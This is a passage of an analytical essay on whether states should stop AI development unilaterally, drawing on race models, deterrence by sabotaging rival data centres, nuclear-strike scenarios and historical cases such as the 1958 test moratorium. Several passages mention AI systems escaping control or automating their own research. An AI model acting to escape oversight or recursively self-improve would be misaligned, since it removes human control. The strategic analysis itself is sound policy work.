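A large lead makes it easier for the frontrunner to be cautious, but it does not always make the laggard cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) compares a laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and one level with the leader will not risk being caught cheating. But a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

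Their preliminary working paper models two states that learn about a technology. In each round, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that knows more can achieve the same performance more safely, and the danger disappears at the highest of three levels of knowledge.

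If the states are hostile and the laggard's technology is reasonably effective, the laggard deploys it before it understands the risks. Catching up would lower the risk, because the laggard could then deploy something equally powerful more safely. If hostility is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak, the laggard waits, and the risk rises as it catches up. So a pause by the frontrunner could lower the risk by making a desperate laggard more cautious, or raise it by drawing a laggard that had given up back into the race.

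The model also includes a case in which the frontrunner reduces the risk. Because a disaster harms both sides, a frontrunner may deploy early to win before a reckless laggard causes one. This resembles Tan's saviour premium. Stafford and colleagues find that this motive for hurrying disappears when each state is harmed only by its own disasters, although desperate laggards remain dangerous.

A shared danger can still deter both states. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can be content to wait, and above 20% the frontrunner can be too. Making the technology slightly safer can therefore increase the overall danger, because states start using a version they had avoided. Reducing hostility doesn't have this drawback, because in all three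 of these older models, states that care less about losing take no greater risks.

The models differ more on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could be anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither knows any capabilities, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Public information is dangerous here because two teams that discover they are almost level will both skimp on safety to get ahead. With five teams instead of two, the risk rises from zero to 60% when nobody knows any capabilities, and from 42% to 67% when everyone knows all of them.

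Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race, so the team with the highest score does not always win. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety gives a team a better chance of winning. In a very decisive race between hostile states, public information is still more dangerous than private information. In a less decisive one, public information is safer, because a weak team that can see how far behind it is has little reason to take risks.

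They illustrate this with four historical cases. The Soviet Union hid how few missiles it had, and the United States, thinking it was far behind, built many. Countries without nuclear weapons can see how far they are behind the nuclear powers, and most accept the limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sputnik revealed a close race and intensified it. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race. Four cases cannot establish the pattern, and each has other possible explanations. Most countries that stayed out of the nuclear race, for example, had allies to protect them or no enemy threatening enough to justify the expense.

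These results suggest that a frontrunner thinking of stopping does better to be open about its lead while the lead is large and winning still depends heavily on luck. As the rival gets close, openness could provoke it to rush. But a secret pause would not reassure a rival that was hurrying because it feared being beaten.

### Banning dangerous AI at home

The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2024 that governments would not need an agreement to stop. He wrote that it is not in the interest of the United States to let an American company build an AGI that nobody can control, since that would disempower the American government along with everyone else. The Chinese Communist Party has the same reason to stop Chinese companies. Each government would therefore ban such systems at home, and both would then want to extend the ban to the rest of the world. Under Tegmark's proposal, companies could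 still build powerful AI tools if they showed that people could control them.

A reader objected that some leaders might fear permanent authoritarian rule more than extinction. If they thought a rival was likely to use AGI to dominate the world, they might accept a considerable risk of losing control to build it first. Tegmark replied that it would still be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. His reply is strong if nobody can control the technology, because the rival could not use it to dominate anyone either, but it is weaker if the rival has a fair chance of keeping control.

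The worked example gives some support to Tegmark's view when the danger is close to certain. If there is a single hazard, the rival builds, and the risk is 95%, building is better than holding back by only 0.05, because a safe prize is very unlikely. The cost of the project could easily outweigh that advantage, and so could adding less than one percentage point to the risk. At a 20% risk, the advantage of building is sixteen times as large. Tegmark's argument from self-interest therefore works only if leaders believe that control would almost certainly fail or that their own project adds substantially to the danger.

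But a domestic ban does not directly affect foreign systems. In the 95% example, a state that bans AGI at home still faces a 95% chance of catastrophe if its rival carries on, so the ban is sensible but makes the state barely any safer. By contrast, a ban on an unsafe reactor design protects people at home who would have lived near the reactors, even if other countries keep building them.

The problem gets worse as more developers become able to build the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so the least cautious developer may build it first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others use the term "unilateralist's curse" for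 this kind of problem, in which any one of many groups can take a dangerous step and the outcome depends on the group that worries least.

Suppose six projects each carry a separate 20% risk of catastrophe. Five of them together produce a 67% chance of catastrophe, and the sixth adds between six and seven points, so stopping one project alone would leave most of the danger in place. But its owner would give up less by stopping than in a race between two, because one competitor among six has only a one-in-six chance of winning. With the payoffs of the worked example, a state would do better to stop at any risk above 4%, compared with 11% when it had a single rival. A government could therefore have a good selfish reason to ban its own project and still be in great danger from the others.

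Tegmark expects self-interest to persuade other governments to hold back too. When asked what the United States should do if China were plainly determined to build AGI, he answered that the Chinese government had no interest in being disempowered either. He also thinks leaders in both countries don't yet understand the payoffs, partly because AI companies have persuaded them that somebody will work out how to control AGI in time. A government that did understand the payoffs could protect its citizens from its own companies, but it would still have to persuade or stop the governments that didn't.

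## Whether military and economic advantages recreate the nuclear dilemma

A government that bans dangerous AI at home must still consider that a rival might build it and keep control of it. The danger would then come from the rival, as it does with nuclear weapons, and would grow with the military and economic rewards of building the AI first.

### The claim of a decisive advantage

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and fit a century of military invention into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military effect of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with guided bombs, better sensors and early stealth aircraft beat it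 in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

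Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is weak evidence about a war against a country that has them. Even against such a country, Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy used them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and automated factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

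The comparison with disarmament depends heavily on whether he is right about this. A state that dismantles its nuclear weapons gives up its second strike. A nuclear-armed state that forgoes superintelligence loses the AI race but keeps its missiles, and it can still threaten its rival's cities unless the rival's AI can disable the missiles.

### Whether AI could disable a second strike

Nikita Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a nuclear first strike would be suicidal as long as both powers can retaliate after being hit. To prevent retaliation, an attacker with advanced AI might try to destroy the enemy's weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

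To destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, an attacker must do several difficult things at once, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). It must strike too fast for the enemy to launch on warning, or disable the warning system. It must track every missile submarine and sink them all within minutes. It must also find the mobile launchers that Russia and China can scatter in a crisis.

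The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could make such an attack reliable. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), he points out that the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it. An AI could run simulations, but the attacker would have no good way to check their estimate of success. The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and move submarines to places such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships cannot follow.

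Fearon is just as sceptical about a perfect missile defence. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a nuclear bomb does not have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China or South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon infers that even an enormous economic lead from AI would not allow a state to conquer a nuclear power. The leading state might still win disputes that matter less to the other side.

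One reply is that the defender may not have time to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's Columbia-class missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI found new weaknesses every year, a country that needed a decade to change its forces could fall behind.

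But the attacker also needs factories to make drones and interceptors, and armed forces take a long time to learn to use a new weapon. An attack made entirely of software would avoid most of these delays, so command networks are probably the weakest point. Fearon would isolate them more strictly and encrypt the links that have to remain. He says he would be surprised if there were no secure way to do this. That is a reasonable guess, but a government would want stronger evidence before letting a rival get far ahead.

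Leaders may also act on a mistaken fear of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent "trampling", a state's use of an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. A rival's lead could therefore cause a crisis even if Fearon is right about what the technology can do.

### Advantages short of superintelligence

AI can be very useful to an army without defeating anyone's nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish "subnuclear dominance", an overwhelming advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns it. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure would provide subnuclear dominance, as might a new generation of drones. Fearon expects smaller gains that could still decide a local war. Drones helped Azerbaijan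 conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

A system like this is a rival-directed weapon if its owner can control it. A hacking system that attacked only the targets it was given would endanger its owner mainly through retaliation. Loss of control would be unlikely, so the shared danger would do little to discourage anyone from building it. In the running example, a state that builds alone at a 1% risk gets 0.99 − 0.09 = +0.9, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the nuclear analogy works well for this kind of AI.

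Military AI can create a shared danger by making nuclear war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that it leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that a weaker nuclear state that is losing ground might automate its launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. But this danger depends on how an adversary responds, and a state that stops alone does nothing to keep its rival from automating its forces.

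### How large and lasting a lead would be

Aschenbrenner is right only if someone gets far ahead and stays there long enough to use the advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this will happen. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but might not dominate one only slightly behind.

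A laggard can also catch up by stealing the frontrunner's model or by training its own on that model's answers, which engineers call distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined operation by a major state. They put AI companies at level two or three.

A frontrunner can help its rivals just by showing them what works. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Companies also use distillation, training their models on the outputs of a rival's model, on a large scale. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts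 to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage lies in factories and unwritten know-how. A lead in AI might last too if AI systems took over AI research and each improvement sped up the next. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that process. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the faster it went, the more likely the leading state would be to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage over anyone.

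They summarise their argument in payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They reduce the mutual race to 1 to allow for catastrophic risks. Then they reduce racing alone to 3, because winning is less likely to bring domination than racers think, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

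This is correct only in a strict sense. With those numbers, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains 1 by racing if its rival races, so a cautious state would still race. The conclusion is much stronger if the risk of losing control also lowers the payoff for racing alone, because the game is a stag hunt once that payoff is below 3.

### What a heavier loss does to the choice

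Nobody knows how bad it would be to come second, and the running example depends heavily on it. In the version where each project is a separate hazard, losing counted as −1 for a state, and holding back against a rival that builds became rational once p, the risk from each project, was above 11%. Suppose losing counts as −5 instead, because the winner could cripple the loser's armed forces or economy.

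If the rival's system turns out to be safe, a state that held back gets −5. A state that built gets −9 if its own system fails. If its own system is safe too, it has an even chance of +1 or −5, which averages −2. Building is therefore better if

(1 − p)(−2) − 9p > −5

which means that p is below 3/7, or about 43%. The table shows how much risk each project has to carry before a state does better to hold back.

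| Winning / coming second | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | 10% | 11% |
| +1 / −5 | 10% | 43% |
| +5 / −5 | 36% | 56% |

The worse loss in the second row leaves the first threshold at 10%, as Ikaxas's argument implies. Between 10% and 43% the game is a stag hunt, so the fear of losing does not recreate the prisoner's dilemma. But that fear nearly quadruples the minimum risk at which a state could sensibly stop without waiting for its rival.

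A bigger prize recreates the dilemma. The state in the second row fears domination. The state in the third row also hopes to dominate, so it is tempted to build at any risk below 36%, even if its rival has stopped. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two states apart, because both are building as fast as they can.

These thresholds assume that the loser's system remains a hazard after someone else has won. This fits subnuclear dominance, under which other countries can still run their own projects. A strategic monopoly would leave only the winner's system as a hazard, which weakens the case for stopping alone. In that case, if losing is valued at −5 and the risk is 20%, building beats holding back by 2.4, and a higher risk narrows that advantage without reversing it.

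Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials will reason this way. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect some governments could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states can stop one another from building superintelligence even without trust, because rivals would disable any state's project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

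A rival could begin by spying on the developers. It could then secretly sabotage the project, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would be among the most extreme options. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this kind of deterrence already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and very hard to defend. Burying one deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

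They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking and autonomous operation. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Under MAIM, a state that stops building superintelligence while its rivals continue can still threaten their projects with its spies, hackers and missiles. Unilateral nuclear disarmament is different because the state gives up the weapons it uses to deter its enemy.

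The running example suggests how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose there is a single hazard of 20% and losing counts as −1. If the state can sabotage its rival equally well whether or not the state itself is building, the choice depends only on the probability that the rival is out of the race for any reason. Holding back is better if that probability is above 44%, the same threshold as when the state had to rely on trust. If losing counts as −5, the threshold is 71%. Neither threshold includes the cost of the sabotage or the risk that it starts a war.

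The rival can make the same threat in return. A government that doubts it could lose control of its AI, and so sees no shared danger, might still hold back because it expects other countries to wreck the project.

Past cases give reason to doubt that governments would carry out such threats in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment plant, but the programme recovered.

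Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it, because better algorithms and chips will eventually allow developers to train advanced systems without huge data centres. They add that if projects became resistant to hacking, missile strikes would be the only option left, and a government might hit a data centre that was not doing what it suspected. Deterrence also fails, in their view, if one side does not know that the other regards its project as intolerable. They still think deterrence deserves study, because a race carries a risk of nuclear escalation too.

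MAIM also needs data centres to stay vulnerable, which other strategists regard as a mistake. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to attack and to prepare defences against whatever its rivals build. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. But making an AI industry harder to attack also makes it harder for rivals to stop, so their own restraint depends more on trust.

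Sabotaging rivals would make stopping alone more bearable for a country such as the United States or China. It would not help a company, which cannot lawfully attack its competitors, and it would not help a small state much.

### A weapon that earns money

Nuclear weapons are an expense. In 2025 the US Congressional Budget Office projected that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent a combined $100 billion or so in 2024.

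AI brings in comparable sums. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion. Both figures are unaudited and project a recent period over a whole year. The chip designer Nvidia reported unaudited revenue of $96 billion for the quarter to 26 July, almost as much as the campaign's estimate of a year's nuclear spending worldwide.

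Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Actual spending may differ, and not all of it is for AI. The planned total is several times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so much of the money is a bet on future profits.

Disarmament saves a government money, although it will upset the towns and companies that depend on the arsenal for income. If the government stops AI development, however, it gives up income and puts a large amount of its citizens' investments at risk. Abraham and colleagues' RAND report suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster AI development.

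The LessWrong post's payoffs for building nuclear weapons can be adapted to a technology that benefits its owner. In the post, an arsenal lowers its owner's payoff by 1, and a state with the only arsenal can take 2 from its rival. Suppose that AI instead raises its owner's payoff by 1, that everything else is the same, and that nobody can lose control of it. Building alone is then worth 3, a mutual race 1, mutual restraint 0 and holding back alone −2. Both states prefer the mutual race to mutual restraint, so the game is Deadlock and a treaty would achieve nothing.

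Now suppose that building also risks a catastrophe that would harm both states. Let h be the expected harm to each state, and assume it is the same whether one of them builds or both do. This harm lowers every payoff except the one for mutual restraint.

| Expected harm | Order of payoffs | Game |
|---|---|---|
| h below 1 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |
| h between 1 and 3 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
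| h above 3 | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt |

The cost of a nuclear arsenal gives both sides a reason to want an agreement. Because AI is profitable, only its danger can give them such a reason. A moderate danger produces the nuclear dilemma, while a severe one produces a problem that is easier to solve. In all three rows, a state whose rival builds still gains 3 by building too, because h is the same whether or not it builds.

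### Sharing the gains

Military superiority is relative, so two rivals cannot both have it, but both can profit from AI. People in the country that comes second can buy the winner's products, and companies there can copy those products or build cheaper ones.

Developers behind the frontier have so far trailed it by only months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The two averages cover different sets of models.

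More recent test scores show a clear gap, but it is hard to convert into months. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis's index. The Chinese company Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the leading open-weight model, scored 46.

A short lag makes restraint less attractive to the frontrunner and more attractive to the laggard. A frontrunner that froze its models could expect to lose its lead within about a year, or somewhat later if its rivals had depended on copying it. A laggard that stopped research could still use whatever the frontrunner sold or published. In a purely commercial race, the laggard might even benefit from being second, since the frontrunner would pay for the research.

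Suppose that coming second safely counts as +0.5, half the value of winning. With separate hazards, a state whose rival builds does better to hold back at any risk above about 2.6%, compared with 11% when losing counted as −1, because it gets half the value of winning without adding a second hazard. If its rival holds back, there is no benefit to share, and the state is tempted to build at any risk below 10%. At a risk of 8%, this is a game of Chicken, in which each state would build only if the other held back.

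*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, which is more plausible for armies than for markets. Arbel and Tokson observe that customers switch between AI models according to price and convenience, and that AI products show few of the network effects that kept earlier technology companies dominant. They concede that both sides have strong arguments.

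RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) finds in simulations that an early lead can fade as technology spreads, or a modest lead can grow into extreme dominance. The second outcome is possible even if AI never improves itself, because widely used systems collect data that improve them, and the profits pay for infrastructure that rivals cannot afford. A laggard gains much more by responding early than by trying to stop the leader later. If leads compound, the follower's share shrinks, and a rich enough winner could turn its economic advantage into a military one.

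Shared gains also do little to compensate the company that stops. Its shareholders lose their money, even though its customers can buy from a competitor and its country may be barely affected.

### Whether a state could keep the useful AI

A state would give up much less through restraint if it could forgo superintelligence and keep the AI that people already pay for. In the running example, suppose that useful AI provides 0.8 of the benefit of winning. Superintelligence would then add only 0.2, and the state would lose 9.8 in a catastrophe. It would no longer want to build alone if the risk exceeded 0.2 / (0.2 + 9.8), or 2%, down from 10%.

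Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that governments can tell the two apart. They would leave data centres that run consumer services alone and threaten only destabilising projects. They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. An AI inspector could check that nobody was attempting this by reading a company's code on site and reporting only whether the company was complying. They admit that this technique is speculative. Tegmark makes a similar distinction in proposing to permit AI tools that people can control.

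Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, are much more pessimistic about inspection. They say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and both are spread throughout the economy. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's other forces, but one who examined an AI model closely enough to verify an agreement might learn industrial secrets and military weaknesses, so governments would refuse to let inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies should instead form a cartel that requires military AI to carry distinctive markings or run on separate hardware.

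Their argument is mainly about separating civilian from military AI, whereas an agreement on superintelligence could ignore what a system was for. A superintelligence that escaped from a drug company would be no safer than one that escaped from an army, and markings on weapons would not help anyone find it. The agreement could limit how much computing power went into training a system, or how much AI research the system did without people. Inspectors would still need access, but perhaps not to everything.

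Useful AI is hard to separate from dangerous AI because software engineering and scientific research, which are among the most valuable things AI can do, are also what an AI would need to build a better AI. A company that sold an excellent automated programmer would already have much of what an intelligence recursion requires. And as algorithms improve, a limit on computing power that is safe one year may be too loose the next.

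A state could address this by setting the limit well below the level it considers dangerous. It would then lose some useful products but keep most of today's. This looks feasible for a ban on fully automated AI research or on much larger training runs, which are identifiable activities, but much less so for a ban on a level of intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure in advance. The 0.8 in the calculation above is therefore optimistic if the most profitable systems prove to be those just below the limit.

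Even if states could perfectly separate useful AI from superintelligence, each would still fear coming second. Useful AI reduces what a state would gain by building superintelligence, but the state would still fall behind if a rival built it. If losing counts as −5, stopping alone is still rational only when the risk is above 43%. To lower that threshold, the state would have to make losing less harmful, for instance by hiding its missiles better or using the AI it has kept to defend its networks. If such measures changed the value of losing from −5 to −1, the threshold would fall to 11%.

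## Earlier weapons and experiments that endangered their makers

Governments have previously built weapons that could harm their own people without any enemy action. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, worried that the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Nuclear tests scattered radioactive fallout over the countries that carried them out, and germs used as a weapon could drift back over the army that released them. In each case somebody held back or discussed holding back, though the danger to the makers was rarely the main reason.

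### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether such a bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, which might make neighbouring nuclei fuse as well. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, said in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he worked through the problem himself and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

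A fire of this kind spreads only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air gives off radiation, and because the surrounding air is transparent, the radiation escapes instead of heating the next layer. Bethe (2020), in an article first printed in 1946, explains that the Sun can keep burning because radiation takes so long to get out of it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a report of August 1946. Where they lacked measurements they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Even so, they found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. But they left open a "distant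 possibility" of some less simple kind of burning and called further work "highly desirable", as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy.

They wrote this a year after Trinity, the first bomb test, which took place in July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but Wellerstein has seen only references to it, so he cannot say exactly what reasoning the project relied on when it went ahead. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not possibly ignite the atmosphere. He said the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the old doubts to make his new confidence more impressive.

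In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that a nuclear bomb could ignite a fusion reaction that spread through the oceans only if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it does. They found that even then, the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

### Whether anyone considered stopping

The main evidence that anyone thought of stopping comes from Compton, who recalled in a 1956 memoir that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would let the project continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan reports the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

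There are good reasons to doubt the number. Buck had no scientific training, and many of the quotations in her article match Compton's memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was simply impossible. He also said that Compton kept worrying because he never saw the calculations. Teller, however, told an interviewer for Web of Stories that the early work had given an assurance of "one in a million", which later work improved to one in many trillions. He was speaking decades afterwards and may have been echoing the story.

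If Compton's limit of three in a million is genuine, it implies an extreme aversion to the risk. In Ikaxas's formula, a crossover at that probability means the catastrophe is more than 300,000 times as bad as winning is good. Amodei and Musk have put the risk from AI at 10% or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

However, the formula assumes a rival that holds back, and Compton believed that Germany was working on a bomb. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that if air could burn, a German bomb would have ignited it just as an American one would. The two projects formed a single hazard, of the kind that cancels out in Tan's model. If the Nazis were sure to finish, preferring Nazi rule to the end of the world was therefore no reason to stop alone. It would have been a reason if Germany was likely to be slow or to fail. Germany did fail, as its scientists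 never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, but nobody in Berkeley could have known that in 1942.

German leaders had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stop and got no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was not pleased but also joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. Nautilus, however, attributes the weakness of the German project to the scientists' doubts that they could deliver a bomb in time for the war and to money going to the V-2 rocket.

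The Americans kept working while they checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Teller recalled that Compton used the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory, so the fear of destroying the world may have contributed to the founding of Los Alamos. By the time of the Trinity test, the danger was mostly a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on it. But James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw a much bigger and longer flash than he had expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

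Ord credits the physicists with taking the question seriously but thinks they checked it under bad conditions. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He would have had a second team repeat the analysis independently and another argue the case for stopping. He also points to a later mistake by the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, who had spent longer on their yield calculation than their predecessors had spent on the atmosphere. They expected the 1954 test to yield about five megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb was three times as powerful as predicted.

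### Fallout and the moratorium of 1958

Bravo's fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one man's death. The accident alarmed people around the world when tests were becoming routine. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

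Much of the fallout landed on the testers' own citizens. The Saturday Evening Post's *Nuclear Fallout* (2019) revisits a 1959 article that said fallout was thicker on the United States than anywhere else on Earth. In 2001, American government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the country. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, denied at the time that they did any harm, although its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. The denial was easy to keep up because the harm came as extra cancers spread over decades, and doctors could not tell which cancers the fallout had caused.

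On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping its nuclear tests. In a message to Western leaders, Khrushchev gave public health as the reason, according to a newspaper report from that week (Papers Past, *End of Nuclear Tests*). He reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers kept testing. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, answered that the Soviet Union had just finished an exceptionally intense series of tests and knew that an American series was about to begin. He also claimed that American tests "cannot appreciably affect human health".

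The Soviet Union gave up very little by halting its tests, and both governments treated the halt partly as a contest for public opinion. While discussing his reply, Eisenhower liked one suggestion because it might "make Khrushchev squirm", as the Office of the Historian's *149. Editorial Note* records. His advisers were also studying what each country would lose if tests ended on various dates. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Transmittal of Report* (1958), which forwarded that study, is dated three days before the Soviet announcement.

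But Burr and Montford say that the Soviet move put Washington under great pressure, and within five months it had helped produce an agreement. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. All three countries then rushed through more tests before the deadline, so the unilateral Soviet halt lasted only about six months. A joint moratorium replaced it in early November 1958.

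The moratorium on nuclear testing held for almost three years while negotiators tried to make it permanent. They came close in the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of settling the remaining points at that month's summit disappeared. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. A large test series takes months to prepare, so the preparations must have begun during the talks.

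President Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. Time's *The Atom* reports that Bethe, a longstanding opponent of testing, supplied the decisive argument. He had studied the Soviet explosions and found that the Soviets had made great progress in getting more power from lighter weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set off more than 200 bombs in 1961 and 1962. Fallout was as dangerous as it had been in 1958, but each government now saw more to gain from testing, or more to fear from the other side's tests.

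### The treaty of 1963

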